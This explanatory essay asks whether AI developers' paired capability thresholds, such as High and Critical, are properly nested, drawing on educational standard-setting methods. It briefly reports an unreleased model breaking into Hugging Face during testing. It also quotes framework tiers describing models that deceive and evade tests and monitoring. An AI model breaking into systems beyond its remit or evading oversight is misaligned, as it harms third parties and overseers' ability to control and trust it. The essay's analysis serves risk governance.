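# Do Adjacent AI Capability Levels Form a Coherent Progression? Vertical Articulation of Level Descriptors

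## Capability levels, descriptors and the question of order

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies that describe dangerous abilities a model might acquire and what they will do once a model has them. These policies often set a lower and a higher level for one kind of danger. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the lower level for biological and chemical weapons, High, if it gives people with basic training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known threats. It reaches the higher level, Critical, if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" or if, with access to the right equipment, it can make a biological threat with no human help.

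The definitions do not rule out a model that meets the Critical description without meeting the High one, although the names suggest that Critical is a greater degree of High. High concerns a beginner who wants to make something that already exists, while the first part of Critical concerns a specialist who wants to make something new. A model that was excellent at designing molecules but bad at explaining laboratory work might be very useful to the specialist, who already knows the laboratory work, and of little use to the beginner. Such a model may never exist, but a company that scales its precautions to these levels has a reason to find out whether it could.

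People who design educational tests have dealt with the same question for much longer, and their vocabulary also applies here. A *descriptor* is the written statement of what a test-taker, or here an AI system, can do at a given level. A *threshold* is the point at or above which a model counts as having the described capability. The lower and upper thresholds that one developer sets for the same domain form a *pair*.

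### From threat model to release decision

A frontier safety framework is a developer's written policy for identifying when its most advanced ("frontier") models could contribute to severe harm, and for reducing that risk. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, tied capability levels to precautions. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level. GovAI adds that such frameworks have since served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

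To define a capability level, a developer starts with a *threat model*, an account of who might cause a catastrophe with a model's help and how, and works backwards to what the model would have to be able to do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a Critical Capability Level this way, as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model needs to cause severe harm along one of the main foreseeable paths. The level's descriptor describes those capabilities in words.

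Since a descriptor is prose, someone has to judge whether a model fits it. Developers do this by running *evaluations*, usually a mix of automated benchmarks and probing by experts. Google also sets "alert thresholds" somewhat below its critical levels, to flag a model that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

When the danger comes from help that a model gives to people, the relevant measure is *uplift*, which is how much better people perform a task with the model than with a stated baseline of other tools. OpenAI's High level for weapons uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and its High level for AI research uses the company's own researchers as they worked in 2024. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives, as an example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The same model will tend to show more uplift against older tools, so two thresholds with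 different baselines are not on the same scale even if their wording otherwise matches.

A *safeguard* is a measure that a threshold triggers, such as a filter against misuse, monitoring of the model's actions, or protection of the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether to deploy the model. The leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Since summer 2026, OpenAI has also required a safety review each time a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

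OpenAI's Astra went through the whole sequence in 2026. The threat was an attack on well-defended computer systems, either by a malicious user or by the model acting on its own. The Critical descriptor for cybersecurity includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many such systems without human intervention. In expert-led tests, Astra found such flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. By then, it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release and trained the model to refuse forbidden cyber assistance. In a set of tests that try to trick models into giving such assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then judged the remaining risk low enough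 for release, but at first opened the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers. It had thus made two separate judgements, that the test results amounted to the capability in the descriptor and that the safeguards were sufficient for that capability.

Thresholds derived from different threat models may form a coherent progression, but the method does not guarantee it. A school board writing descriptors for successive grades divides up a single subject, whereas a safety team starts from several possible catastrophes and derives a capability from each. OpenAI reserves High for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical for those that present a "qualitatively new threat vector" without ready precedent. These definitions distinguish between kinds of threat, and neither specifies an amount of any one ability.

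### Three frameworks and their current versions

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development as well.

This version may not last. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) attributes the rewrite to the finding that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity and to an incident in which an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not published a replacement by early December.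 The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), the safety document that accompanied a release on 17 November, still has separate evaluations for High and Critical, so the two levels remain in use. OpenAI (2026) also published a Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance in May, but in it the company calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, its fifth version in five months. It centers on a table that lists, for each capability threshold, Anthropic's own planned safeguards and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. The table has separate thresholds for non-novel and novel chemical or biological weapons but only one for AI research, though Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier ones.

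Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, dated 17 April 2026, uses Critical Capability Levels as its main thresholds. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. This version added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for CBRN threats and for machine-learning research and misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend), but not for cyberattack.

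### Thresholds and bands

Much confusion about whether levels "overlap" comes from using "level" to mean both a threshold and a band. A threshold is a line, and a *band* is a range of capability that thresholds mark off. Two thresholds make three bands: below both, between them, and above both.

Bands should not overlap, because each model should fall in exactly one. With thresholds, however, every model that meets the upper descriptor should also meet the lower, just as everyone taller than 180 cm is also taller than 150 cm. A pair of descriptors with this property is *nested*. If *L* is the set of possible models that meet the lower descriptor and *U* the set that meets the upper, nesting means that *U* is a subset of *L*. Of the four possible combinations of meeting or not meeting each descriptor, nesting rules out meeting the upper but not the lower.

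| Meets the lower descriptor | Meets the upper descriptor | Where the model belongs |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Lowest band |
| Yes | No | Middle band |
| Yes | Yes | Top band |
| No | Yes | Nowhere: this case cannot arise if the pair is nested |

The model from the opening example, useful to specialists and useless to beginners, would fall in the last row.

Developers tend to use the name of a threshold for the band above it. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at the "High (rather than Critical) threshold", which places the model in the middle band. In the same post, the company wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. *Cannot rule out* describes the state of the evidence and does not add a fourth band. The tests no longer showed that Astra was below the Critical threshold, but they did not yet show that it was above it.

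A model also has a separate level in each domain. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's determination that GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity but High in biology and chemistry and in AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol is also Critical in cybersecurity but does not reach High in self-improvement. These differences are not a fault in the levels, since nesting only relates thresholds within the same domain.

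Anthropic's threshold for AI research fits the scheme less neatly. In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, the company said it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. A threshold of this kind can sort models into bands only after someone decides what it applies to.

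### Vertical articulation and the release decision

*Vertical articulation* means making and checking descriptors and cut scores (the test scores that separate one level from the next) so that successive grades or levels form a coherent progression. The practice is long established in school testing. For a pair of AI capability levels, it means checking that the upper level includes the lower, and that evaluators can distinguish a model that has reached only the lower level from one that has reached both.

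The check matters because people who decide on releases draw inferences from the order of the levels. Suppose a team finds that a model falls short of the lower descriptor and concludes that it can't reach the upper level either. That follows only if the levels are nested. If they aren't, the team could release without special safeguards a model that helps experts build new weapons. Google's framework treats a model that reaches neither a tracked nor a critical level as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, so wrongly judging that a model reaches neither directly affects those decisions.

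The headings of the GPT-6.2 system card show where such inferences could save work. OpenAI lists evaluations for both High and Critical in biology, only for Critical in cybersecurity, and only for High in AI self-improvement. If each pair of levels is nested, a model that reaches Critical in cybersecurity also reaches High, and GPT-6.2 Sol, which did not reach High in self-improvement, did not reach Critical either. OpenAI may have had other grounds for each finding. It would have needed them for GPT-6.2 Astra, which did reach High in self-improvement, because reaching High does not determine whether a model reaches Critical.

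Two adjacent levels can also be in the right order and still be of little use if nobody can tell which side of the upper line a model is on. Mistakes are serious because the levels have such different consequences. If a model is High in biology, OpenAI requires safeguards before outside users get access. If it is Critical, OpenAI requires a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends measures similar to those for known weapons, but strong enough to hold off well-funded and well-staffed attackers. A reviewer who cannot tell the levels apart will sometimes stop a project unnecessarily and sometimes let one continue that should have stopped.

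Informed people can disagree about even a single threshold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of the risks from automated research, with access to extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Where the boundary between two descriptors is unclear, such disagreements also bear on which set of safeguards applies.

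A developer could avoid part of the problem by treating its two thresholds separately, testing every model against both and applying whatever safeguards follow. Putting the levels in the wrong order would then do less harm, but the developer would have to run both sets of tests each time. It would also need to tell the levels apart just as much as before, to know whether to delay a release or stop development.

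## How educational testing makes levels progress

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required US states to test reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8, and to sort students into at least three levels, including one for proficient performance. Each state therefore needed a descriptor and a cut score for every level in every grade. If a separate group of teachers chose these for each grade, Proficient could be easy to reach in one grade and hard in the next, and a child who learned at a normal pace would seem to fall behind. Specialists responded with *vertically moderated standard setting*, in which people choose cut scores that are consistent across grades. The Institute of Education Sciences (2017), the research arm of the US education department, lists a special journal issue whose introduction describes the policies that made the method necessary.

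### Across levels and across grades

The descriptors for one school subject fit in a table with a column for each grade and a row for each level. Each column shows the rising levels within one grade, such as Basic to Advanced in fourth-grade mathematics, and each row shows the level of the same name in successive grades. *A Guide to Understanding and Developing Performance Level Descriptors* (Perie, 2007) gives the rule for rows: Proficient reading in grade 5 should require more than in grade 4 and less than in grade 6.

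The two directions are easy to confuse because both run from less to more. The levels within a column sort students who took the same test, and a student at Advanced should be able to do what Proficient requires. The tests differ along a row. Nobody expects a second-grade reading test to contain third-grade material, but success in one grade should prepare a student for the next.

A pair of AI thresholds resembles two levels in one column. High and Critical in cybersecurity apply to the same model at the same time, just as Basic and Advanced apply to the same fourth-grader. Educators mostly use "vertical articulation" for comparisons between grades, so anyone who uses the term for AI should make clear that it refers to nesting. Rows have a looser counterpart in AI. A company that uses the name High in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement implies that the three are comparable, as a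 state does when it uses Proficient for both reading and mathematics.

### Writing the descriptors

In Perie's account, policymakers first choose how many levels to have and what to call them. Perie advises using as few as the purpose allows, and typically no more than four. With more levels, writers struggle to describe meaningful differences, and a test's limited measuring power is spread across more cut scores. Perie also relays a recommendation to use neutral names such as Level 1 and Level 2, because words such as "proficient" have meanings of their own. Numbered labels such as Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 still imply an order, though, and that order needs to be checked.

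Policy definitions come next. They state in a sentence or two how demanding each level should be in any subject or grade. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government survey of student achievement, defines Proficient as solid academic performance on challenging subject matter. Basic is partial mastery of what a student needs for proficient work, and Advanced is superior performance beyond Proficient. Because NAEP defines Basic and Advanced in terms of Proficient, the wording puts the levels in order. OpenAI's general definitions of High and Critical have a similar role, but their wording does not order the levels this way.

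Content experts then expand the policy definitions for each subject and grade. In NAEP's descriptors for fourth-grade mathematics, students at Basic can use calculators, rulers and geometric shapes, though not always accurately. Students at Proficient use them appropriately, and students at Advanced show mastery. A higher level can require new abilities or the same abilities to a greater degree. New Jersey's advanced fourth-grade reader consistently does everything in the proficient description and also combines details of a text to generate new ideas. Puerto Rico's descriptors for English keep nearly the same skills from one level to the next and change "usually" to "consistently". In both cases, a student who meets the higher descriptor must also meet the lower one.

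Descriptors also differ in who uses them and when. *Initial Achievement Level Descriptors and College Content-Readiness Policy*, issued in April 2013 by the Smarter Balanced consortium of states, sets out four kinds. *Policy descriptors* state the general goals and rigour of the levels. *Range descriptors* cover what students throughout a level should know and be able to do in a given grade and subject, and they guide test-question writers. *Target descriptors*, which Smarter Balanced calls threshold descriptors, state only the minimum for entering a level, and panels use them to set cut scores. *Reporting descriptors* come after the cut scores and explain to parents and teachers what students with a given result can do. Google's Critical Capability Levels, which it defines as minimal sets of capabilities, come closest to target descriptors.

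Smarter Balanced treats its descriptors as cumulative, so it assumes that a student at Level 3 also has the knowledge and skills of Levels 1 and 2. The scoring does not guarantee this. As Perie points out, most tests let high performance in one area make up for low performance in another, so a student can earn enough points for Level 3 and still lack something that belongs to Level 2. A school can tolerate some of these gaps, but they are a more serious problem for a developer who relies on cumulative levels to decide whether to release a model.

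Descriptor writers also compare neighbouring cells of the table. In *Writing Performance Level Descriptors* (2008), Perie, Hess and Gong suggest asking how Advanced in one grade relates to Basic or Proficient in the next. A proficient third-grader might master the Advanced material of grade 3, start grade 4 at Basic and work back up to Proficient, or might stay at Proficient throughout while the content changes. The Center for Assessment's *Vertically-Articulated Content* (2004) lists three ways in which one grade's content can build on the previous grade's: a wider range of material, a deeper understanding of the same material, or something new.

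Difficulty can also increase in more than one way. A reading task gets harder if the text is more complex or if the question requires deeper reasoning. Perie and colleagues note that descriptor writers have to decide whether to value deep reasoning about an easy text above simpler reasoning about a hard one. AI developers face a similar choice when they compare a model that gives many people a known ability with one that gives a few people a new ability.

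### Setting cut scores and convening a panel

The *Bookmark method* is a common way to turn a descriptor into a cut score. Organisers arrange the test questions in a booklet from easiest to hardest, based on how students performed. Each panelist imagines a student who only just fits the descriptor and marks the last page on which that student would still have about a two-thirds chance of answering correctly. The panelists discuss their choices and mark a page again, and the median page becomes the cut score.

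Once panels have done this for several grades, an *articulation panel* reviews the results together. *Convening an Articulation Panel After a Standard Setting Meeting* (Perie, 2006) describes a half-day meeting of perhaps six to ten people, including members of the original panels and policymakers such as district superintendents. They study the descriptors and the method. Ideally, before they see any comparison across grades, they say whether they expect the share of students reaching Proficient to stay the same, rise or fall from grade to grade. Then they look at the *impact data*, the percentages of students who would reach each level under the proposed cut scores. The organisers may also show them cut scores smoothed statistically across the grades.

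The panelists can keep a cut score or move it within a set range, which may be based on the test's measurement error or the disagreement among the original judges. Perie asks them to make sure any new cut score still matches the descriptor, for instance by looking at the questions around the new bookmark, and to record their reasons. The state board of education usually makes the final decision and can override the panel and adopt the smoothed cut scores.

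### Predicting next year's performance

In *Vertically Moderated Standards*, Ferrara, Johnson and Chen (2004) defined articulation across grades in a way that researchers can test, which is that a standard in one grade should predict performance in the next. They worked with a state that used a diagnostic reading test in grade 2 and an achievement test in grade 3. Second-graders who missed a cut score called On Track would get intensive help. A panel had to decide how well a second-grader must read to be on course to score Proficient in grade 3.

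The two tests differed too much in content and format to be linked statistically. The state had also rejected a plan to draw a straight line from a kindergarten cut score to a grade 3 cut score, because it was wary of assuming that children progress in equal steps. Instead, one panel of 24 set the grade 3 cut score and a second panel of 24 set the cut scores for kindergarten to grade 2. After its first round of placing bookmarks, the second panel learned which page of the grade 2 booklet matched the grade 3 cut score by percentile. Five members of the grade 3 panel joined the discussion of whether to move the bookmarks.

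The final cut scores were 1.27 in grade 2 and 0.88 in grade 3, each on its own test's scale. In each grade, 72% of students reached the cut score. The grade 2 panel had deliberately set a high standard because it worried more about overlooking children who needed help than about helping some who did not.

A proper test of the prediction would have followed the same children for a year. To get an answer sooner, Ferrara and colleagues simulated grade 3 abilities for 9,933 students from their grade 2 results. They combined three patterns of growth (equal gains for all readers, larger gains for weak readers, or larger gains for strong readers) with four amounts of growth. In the scenarios that they had not designed to give a perfect match, 10% to 24% of students missed On Track but went on to reach Proficient.

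No simulated student made the opposite move, from On Track to below Proficient, but this follows from the set-up. The formula did not allow for individual setbacks, and it compared numbers from two separate scales as if they were one. Real children progress less regularly. In *Articulation of Cut Scores in the Context of the Next-Generation Assessments*, Kannan and Sgammato (2017) varied how strongly results in different grades were correlated and found that, as the correlations fell, cut scores based on prediction moved further from their true values, with significant bias at the lower achievement levels.

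Prediction also depends on what happens between the tests. Ferrara and colleagues assume that schools teach the grade 3 material and that children learn it. They also point out that, paradoxically, the grade 2 test appears less accurate the better the extra help works, because more children who missed On Track end up Proficient.

An AI developer who treats a lower threshold as an early warning of an upper one relies on prediction in the same way. The warning could work even if the levels were not nested, and it might fail with nested levels if the next model passed both thresholds at once.

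### Arizona's cut scores in 2015

Arizona followed the full procedure in July 2015 for AzMERIT, its new tests of English and mathematics. According to the technical report in the Arizona State Board of Education's *Notice of Public Meeting* (2015), 81 educators formed eight panels, one for each subject in each of four grade bands. They described students who "just barely" belonged in each level, then placed bookmarks for three cut scores (Partially Proficient, Proficient and Highly Proficient) in two rounds. Before the first round, they saw where the standards of other tests, such as NAEP, would fall in the booklet. Before the second, they saw what percentage of students would reach each level.

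The panels started with anchor grades, including 4, 6 and 8. Their table leaders then met to compare results. Where the percentages varied greatly between grades, the organisers asked the table leaders to consider changes that the questions and descriptors supported. The organisers interpolated cut scores for the remaining grades, and the panelists either endorsed them or looked for a better page nearby.

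| Grade | English: Partially Proficient | English: Proficient | English: Highly Proficient | English: students at Proficient or above | Mathematics: Proficient | Mathematics: students at Proficient or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2497 | 2509 | 2541 | 41% | 3531 | 42% |
| 4 | 2510 | 2523 | 2559 | 39% | 3562 | 42% |
| 5 | 2520 | 2543 | 2578 | 30% | 3595 | 40% |
| 6 | 2532 | 2553 | 2597 | 34% | 3629 | 32% |
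| 7 | 2543 | 2561 | 2600 | 33% | 3652 | 30% |
| 8 | 2551 | 2572 | 2604 | 33% | 3673 | 32% |

The cut scores rise from level to level and from grade to grade, so the same score can place a student at a lower level in a higher grade. In English, a score of 2509 is just enough for Proficient in grade 3 but falls at the top of the lowest level in grade 4. A score of 2541 is just enough for Highly Proficient in grade 3, comfortably Proficient in grade 4, and two points short of Proficient in grade 5.

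These comparisons depend on a *vertical scale*, a single scale for all grades. The Florida Department of Education's *Study of Best Practices for Vertical Scaling and Standard Setting* explains that each grade's test starts with its own scale. Statisticians have to link these scales before anyone can compare grades. The link is looser than the one between two versions of the same test, because tests that differ in difficulty or content cannot be truly equated, according to *South Carolina Standard Setting Study 2*. The Center for Assessment was also concerned that people would use vertical scales to infer mastery of content that a test had not covered. For example, the third-grader's score of 2541 does not show mastery of content that only the fourth-grade test covers, because that student has not taken it.

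Even after moderation, the percentage of students at each level varied unevenly across grades. In English, the share at Proficient or above fell from 41% in grade 3 to 30% in grade 5, and the share at Highly Proficient fell from 10% to 3%. In mathematics, the share at Proficient or above dropped by eight points between grades 5 and 6. The technical report calls the rates "generally consistent". All but one of the 80 panelists who answered the final questionnaire were confident in the levels. This suggests that they accepted the process, but does not establish that they set the cut scores correctly.

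### A scale built from teachers' ratings

Arizona's panels took the order of the levels from the descriptors and used data to help place the cut scores. A Swiss project in the 1990s used data to estimate the order itself. The project supplied descriptors for the Common European Framework of Reference, which now describes foreign-language ability at six levels from A1 to C2. Berger (2016) used a related method to order descriptions of speaking empirically, and associates the approach with Brian North and with a 1998 publication by North and Schneider. North (1996) gives an earlier account in *Description and Assessment of Foreign Language Learning Proficiency*.

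North objected that nearly every existing scale came from the intuition of a single author or a small committee. If an author puts a descriptor at the wrong level, training can make the scale's users agree with one another, but their assessments will still be questionable.

In each of two years, the researchers broke existing scales into individual statements and added new ones, which gave them a pool of about 1,000. In 32 workshops, teachers sorted statements by topic and by level, and the researchers rejected those that the teachers found unclear or placed inconsistently. Teachers then used questionnaires of 50 statements to rate their own students, from 0 for something beyond the student's capabilities to 4 for something clearly below their level. The survey included 100 teachers of English in 1994 and 184 teachers of English, French and German in 1995.

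The researchers analysed the ratings with a *Rasch model*, which puts people and descriptors on the same scale. In its simplest form, for yes-or-no results, the probability that a person with ability *θ* succeeds at a task with difficulty *b* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *b*)).

A person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has an even chance of success. A person about 0.7 units above it has a two-thirds chance, the usual standard in the Bookmark method. The Swiss project used an extended version of this model that adjusts for strict and lenient teachers. Shared statements linked the questionnaires, so the researchers could compare descriptors for beginners with those for advanced learners. A descriptor's position then depended on how teachers rated students against it rather than on where its author had put it.

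The order was stable. The researchers calculated difficulties for 108 listening and speaking statements from the 1995 data alone, and again with many of the statements fixed at their 1994 values. The two sets of results correlated at 0.992. Some of this agreement arose because both analyses used the 1995 ratings, but most of the 1995 teachers taught French or German and the questionnaires were new.

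Other descriptors did not fit. Reading behaved differently from listening and speaking, so the researchers scaled it separately. They dropped the descriptors for sociocultural competence and for activities such as telephoning and formal meetings, which teachers had to guess about because they had not observed their students doing them. A questionnaire for very high levels yielded too little data to analyse. More than a decade later, *Descriptors for C2, C1 (and B2+)* (North, 2007) still divided descriptors for the upper levels into calibrated and non-calibrated ones.

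The researchers also had to decide where one level should end and the next begin, because the data did not determine this. They divided the scale into ten levels at nearly equal intervals, and North accepts that setting such cut-offs is "always a subjective decision". The ratings were also opinions, and for 208 learners assessed by both their teachers and themselves, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.39.

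### Smoothed percentages and uneven learners

An articulation panel can make the percentages smoother without making the levels more meaningful. Schafer and Hou's *Splines and moderated standards* defines moderation as consistency of impact and notes that most states do poorly by this measure. A state where the same share of students passes in every grade would do well, even if its descriptors did not progress at all. Perie wants the panel to focus on whether the percentages are viable, although the check against the descriptors limits how far the panel can smooth them. According to Arizona's report, the percentages should be similar across grades unless the quality of teaching differs. But if teaching is weaker in one grade, smoothing the percentages will hide that.

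In North Carolina, panelists first made three rounds of judgements based only on content, then adjusted the cut scores in separate articulation sessions, according to an outside observer's report for NCDPI, the state's education department. Both sets of cut scores are on record, so a critic can see how much the adjustment changed them.

Panelists do not always follow the percentages, either. In Ferrara and colleagues' study, the median bookmarks did not change after the panel saw the articulation information, although the most extreme bookmarks moved closer to the median. For kindergarten, the matching percentile corresponded to page 49, but the panel finally chose page 54, which lowered the share of children On Track from 77% to 68%. *Vertical Articulation of Cut Scores Across the Grades* (Kannan, 2016) reviews the main methods of articulation and concludes that each has limitations but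 suits certain problems.

Students may also learn in a different order from the one the levels describe. Perie and colleagues want descriptors to reflect how learning progresses, not merely the order of the curriculum. When discussing tests for students with disabilities, they add that some students may struggle with concrete skills yet think very abstractly. Such a student could succeed at an upper level and fail at a lower one.

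Arizona had a related problem before its main workshop. Ten representatives of the state's universities and community colleges reviewed the grade 11 English or Algebra II questions from easiest to hardest and marked those that required knowledge students need in a first college course. The organisers expected the marks to stop somewhere among the harder questions, but they continued to the end. Difficulty therefore did not separate what college students need to know from what they don't. A benchmark that ranks tasks by difficulty could likewise fail to show where a dangerous capability begins.

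### Where the school analogy fails

An articulation panel needs many test-takers because its main evidence is the percentage who reach each level. Arizona had a whole state's students. An AI developer tests a handful of advanced models a year, several of them closely related, and a percentage based on five related models means very little. Data is scarcest at the highest levels. OpenAI had no example of a model at Critical in cybersecurity before Astra, and the Swiss project similarly had too little data on very advanced learners.

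Schools in a state also teach a shared curriculum, with roughly the same material in the same order, so a student who can do fifth-grade work can plausibly do fourth-grade work too. AI models follow no curriculum that teaches them to help beginners with known weapons before helping experts with new ones. A developer may find that general-purpose models acquire these abilities in that order, but it cannot assume they will, and a change in training methods could reverse the order.

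AI capability thresholds also lack a common scale. Those based on uplift use different baselines, and uplift can't be converted into a count of successful cyberattacks. But AI developers have the advantage that they can give a model the tests for two adjacent thresholds on the same day, whereas Ferrara and colleagues would have had to wait a year for the same children to take the next test.

Comparing descriptors requires no test-takers. A few people who know the domain can describe a model that barely reaches the upper threshold, as Arizona's panelists did for students, and check whether that model would also meet every requirement in the lower descriptor.

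## What it takes for two descriptors to be ordered and distinct

A reviewer who compares descriptors without any test-takers needs a way to describe models that nobody has built. A *capability profile* is a full account of what some model, real or imagined, can do and for whom. Each descriptor picks out the set of profiles that fit its wording, so the reviewer can judge whether two levels are in order by comparing their sets. In the 2001 edition of the Common European Framework of Reference, the Council of Europe gives a reason not to rely on a detailed portrait of the typical learner at each level. The features in a long description combine in different ways, so no individual is typical. The same caution applies to models, which can be strong in one part of a domain and weak in another.

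### Three conditions

Let *L* again be the set of profiles that fit the lower descriptor, and *U* the set of profiles that fit the upper one. In the table below, ⊆ means "lies wholly inside" and ⊈ means "does not lie wholly inside".

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Nested | Every profile that fits the upper descriptor also fits the lower | *U* ⊆ *L* |
| Distinct | At least one profile fits the lower descriptor but not the upper | *L* ⊈ *U* |
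| Single progression | Both descriptors set minimums on the same attributes; the upper raises at least one minimum and reduces none | *uᵢ* ≥ *lᵢ* for every attribute *i*, and *uᵢ* > *lᵢ* for at least one |

Two descriptors are *distinguishable* if they are distinct and the available evidence can identify the models that fit only the lower one. A reviewer can check only the first condition on paper.

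The symbols in the last row assume that reviewers can score each attribute so that a higher number is more demanding. The lower descriptor sets a minimum *lᵢ* for each attribute, the upper sets a minimum *uᵢ*, and a model must reach every minimum to meet a descriptor. If any combination of scores is possible, the pair is nested exactly when no upper minimum is below the matching lower one. A model that scores exactly *uᵢ* on every attribute meets the upper descriptor, but it fails the lower if any *uᵢ* is below the matching *lᵢ*. If none is, every model that meets the upper descriptor also meets the lower. To check that the pair is distinct, the reviewer takes a model that scores exactly *lᵢ* on every attribute and looks for an attribute on which it falls short of the upper minimum.

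Two level descriptors can be nested and distinct without forming a single progression. For example, a lower level could require an app to translate a menu, and a higher level could require it to play chess as well. Every app that meets the higher level also meets the lower one, and some apps meet only the lower one. But translating menus is not a step towards playing chess, so reaching the lower level would give no early warning of chess ability. New Jersey's advanced reading level adds generating new ideas from a text to the level below it. The two levels form a single progression only if generating ideas is a further degree of reading skill rather than a separate talent.

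School boards also check that descriptors are distinct. The Illinois State Board of Education's *Guiding Questions for Reviewing Performance Level Descriptors* ask whether there is minimal ambiguity about what separates a "proficient" student from an "approaching" one, and whether expectations overlap a lot or jump significantly between grades. If two levels overlap completely, *U* and *L* are the same set and both levels set the same threshold.

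### Taking a descriptor apart

A reviewer applying these conditions to a published descriptor first has to find its attributes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides misuse scenarios by actor, target and vector (the means of attack). *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists elements that recur in companies' cyber thresholds, including the attacker's skill, the novelty of the attack and the degree of automation. These lists, with scale and the baseline added, give six attributes, and OpenAI's descriptors for High and Critical contain examples of all six.

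| Attribute | More demanding when | Examples from OpenAI's descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | the person has less skill | a novice; an expert |
| How new the result is | nobody has achieved it before | known threats; a novel threat vector |
| How hard the target is | it has better defences | reasonably hardened targets; hardened targets |
| How much a human does | the human does less | no human intervention |
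| At what scale | there are more targets or more damage | many critical systems |
| Against what baseline | the tools in the comparison are better | tools available in 2021 |

The middle column needs care because more of an attribute does not always mean more capability. The Council of Europe makes this point about conversation, where a better learner depends less on the other person to speak slowly, repeat things or help with wording. Likewise, a model is more capable if it needs less human involvement. It is also more capable if it can bring a less skilled person to a given result, since a novice needs more help than an expert to get there.

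An attribute can even change direction partway up a scale. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the lowest tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons includes minor uplift to experts, the middle tier concerns novices, and the top tier includes helping an expert develop a novel threat. The person being helped therefore goes from expert to novice and back to expert. By contrast, the framework's loss-of-control tiers, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory, cover the same abilities throughout. On complex tasks, a model goes from falling short of expert humans to roughly matching them, and then to outperforming the best of them on most projects. Its deception goes from narrow, heavily prompted scenarios to reliable evasion of many kinds of test, and then to evasion that monitoring cannot rule out.

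Descriptors can also omit an attribute. Jackson and colleagues point out that a threshold for automating attacks on hardened targets may not specify whether the model's user is a novice or an expert. If an upper descriptor doesn't specify the user, a model that works only for experts may meet it. That model would fail a lower descriptor that requires help for novices, so the omission is enough to break the nesting. An omission in the lower descriptor doesn't cause this problem, because it only allows more models to meet that descriptor.

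### Ordering a meal and publishing a poem

Suppose a language software company defines two capability levels. At the lower level, a program helps a beginner order a meal abroad. At the upper level, it helps a fluent speaker publish poetry in the foreign language. The descriptors differ in both the user's skill and the difficulty of the task, so they cover only two of the four possible combinations. Most people would still accept this order without hesitation, since publishing poetry is much harder than ordering a meal.

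| | Order a meal | Publish poetry |
|---|---|---|
| **Beginner** | Lower descriptor | Most demanding combination |
| **Fluent speaker** | Least demanding combination | Upper descriptor |

Moving right in the grid makes the task harder, and moving up makes the user less skilled, so either move demands more of the program. A program that could help a beginner publish poetry would presumably meet both descriptors, since it could surely help the beginner order a meal, and a fluent speaker could do at least as well with it as the beginner. But going from the company's lower level to its upper level means moving right, which demands more of the program, and down, which demands less.

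Two imaginary programs show that neither descriptor implies the other. A talking phrasebook with fifty restaurant sentences helps a beginner order a meal but is no use to a poet. It meets only the lower descriptor, so the pair is distinct. An editing program that comments on metre and word choice, entirely in the foreign language, could help a fluent speaker publish, but a beginner in a restaurant could not read its comments. Because this program meets only the upper descriptor, the pair is not nested.

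"Helps" can mean that the user succeeds while using the program, or that the user does better with it than without it (uplift). Fluent speakers can already order a meal alone, so any program helps them in the first sense and none does in the second. A reviewer has to decide which meaning applies before comparing the cells, since a model may show no uplift on an easy task only because the user has no room to improve.

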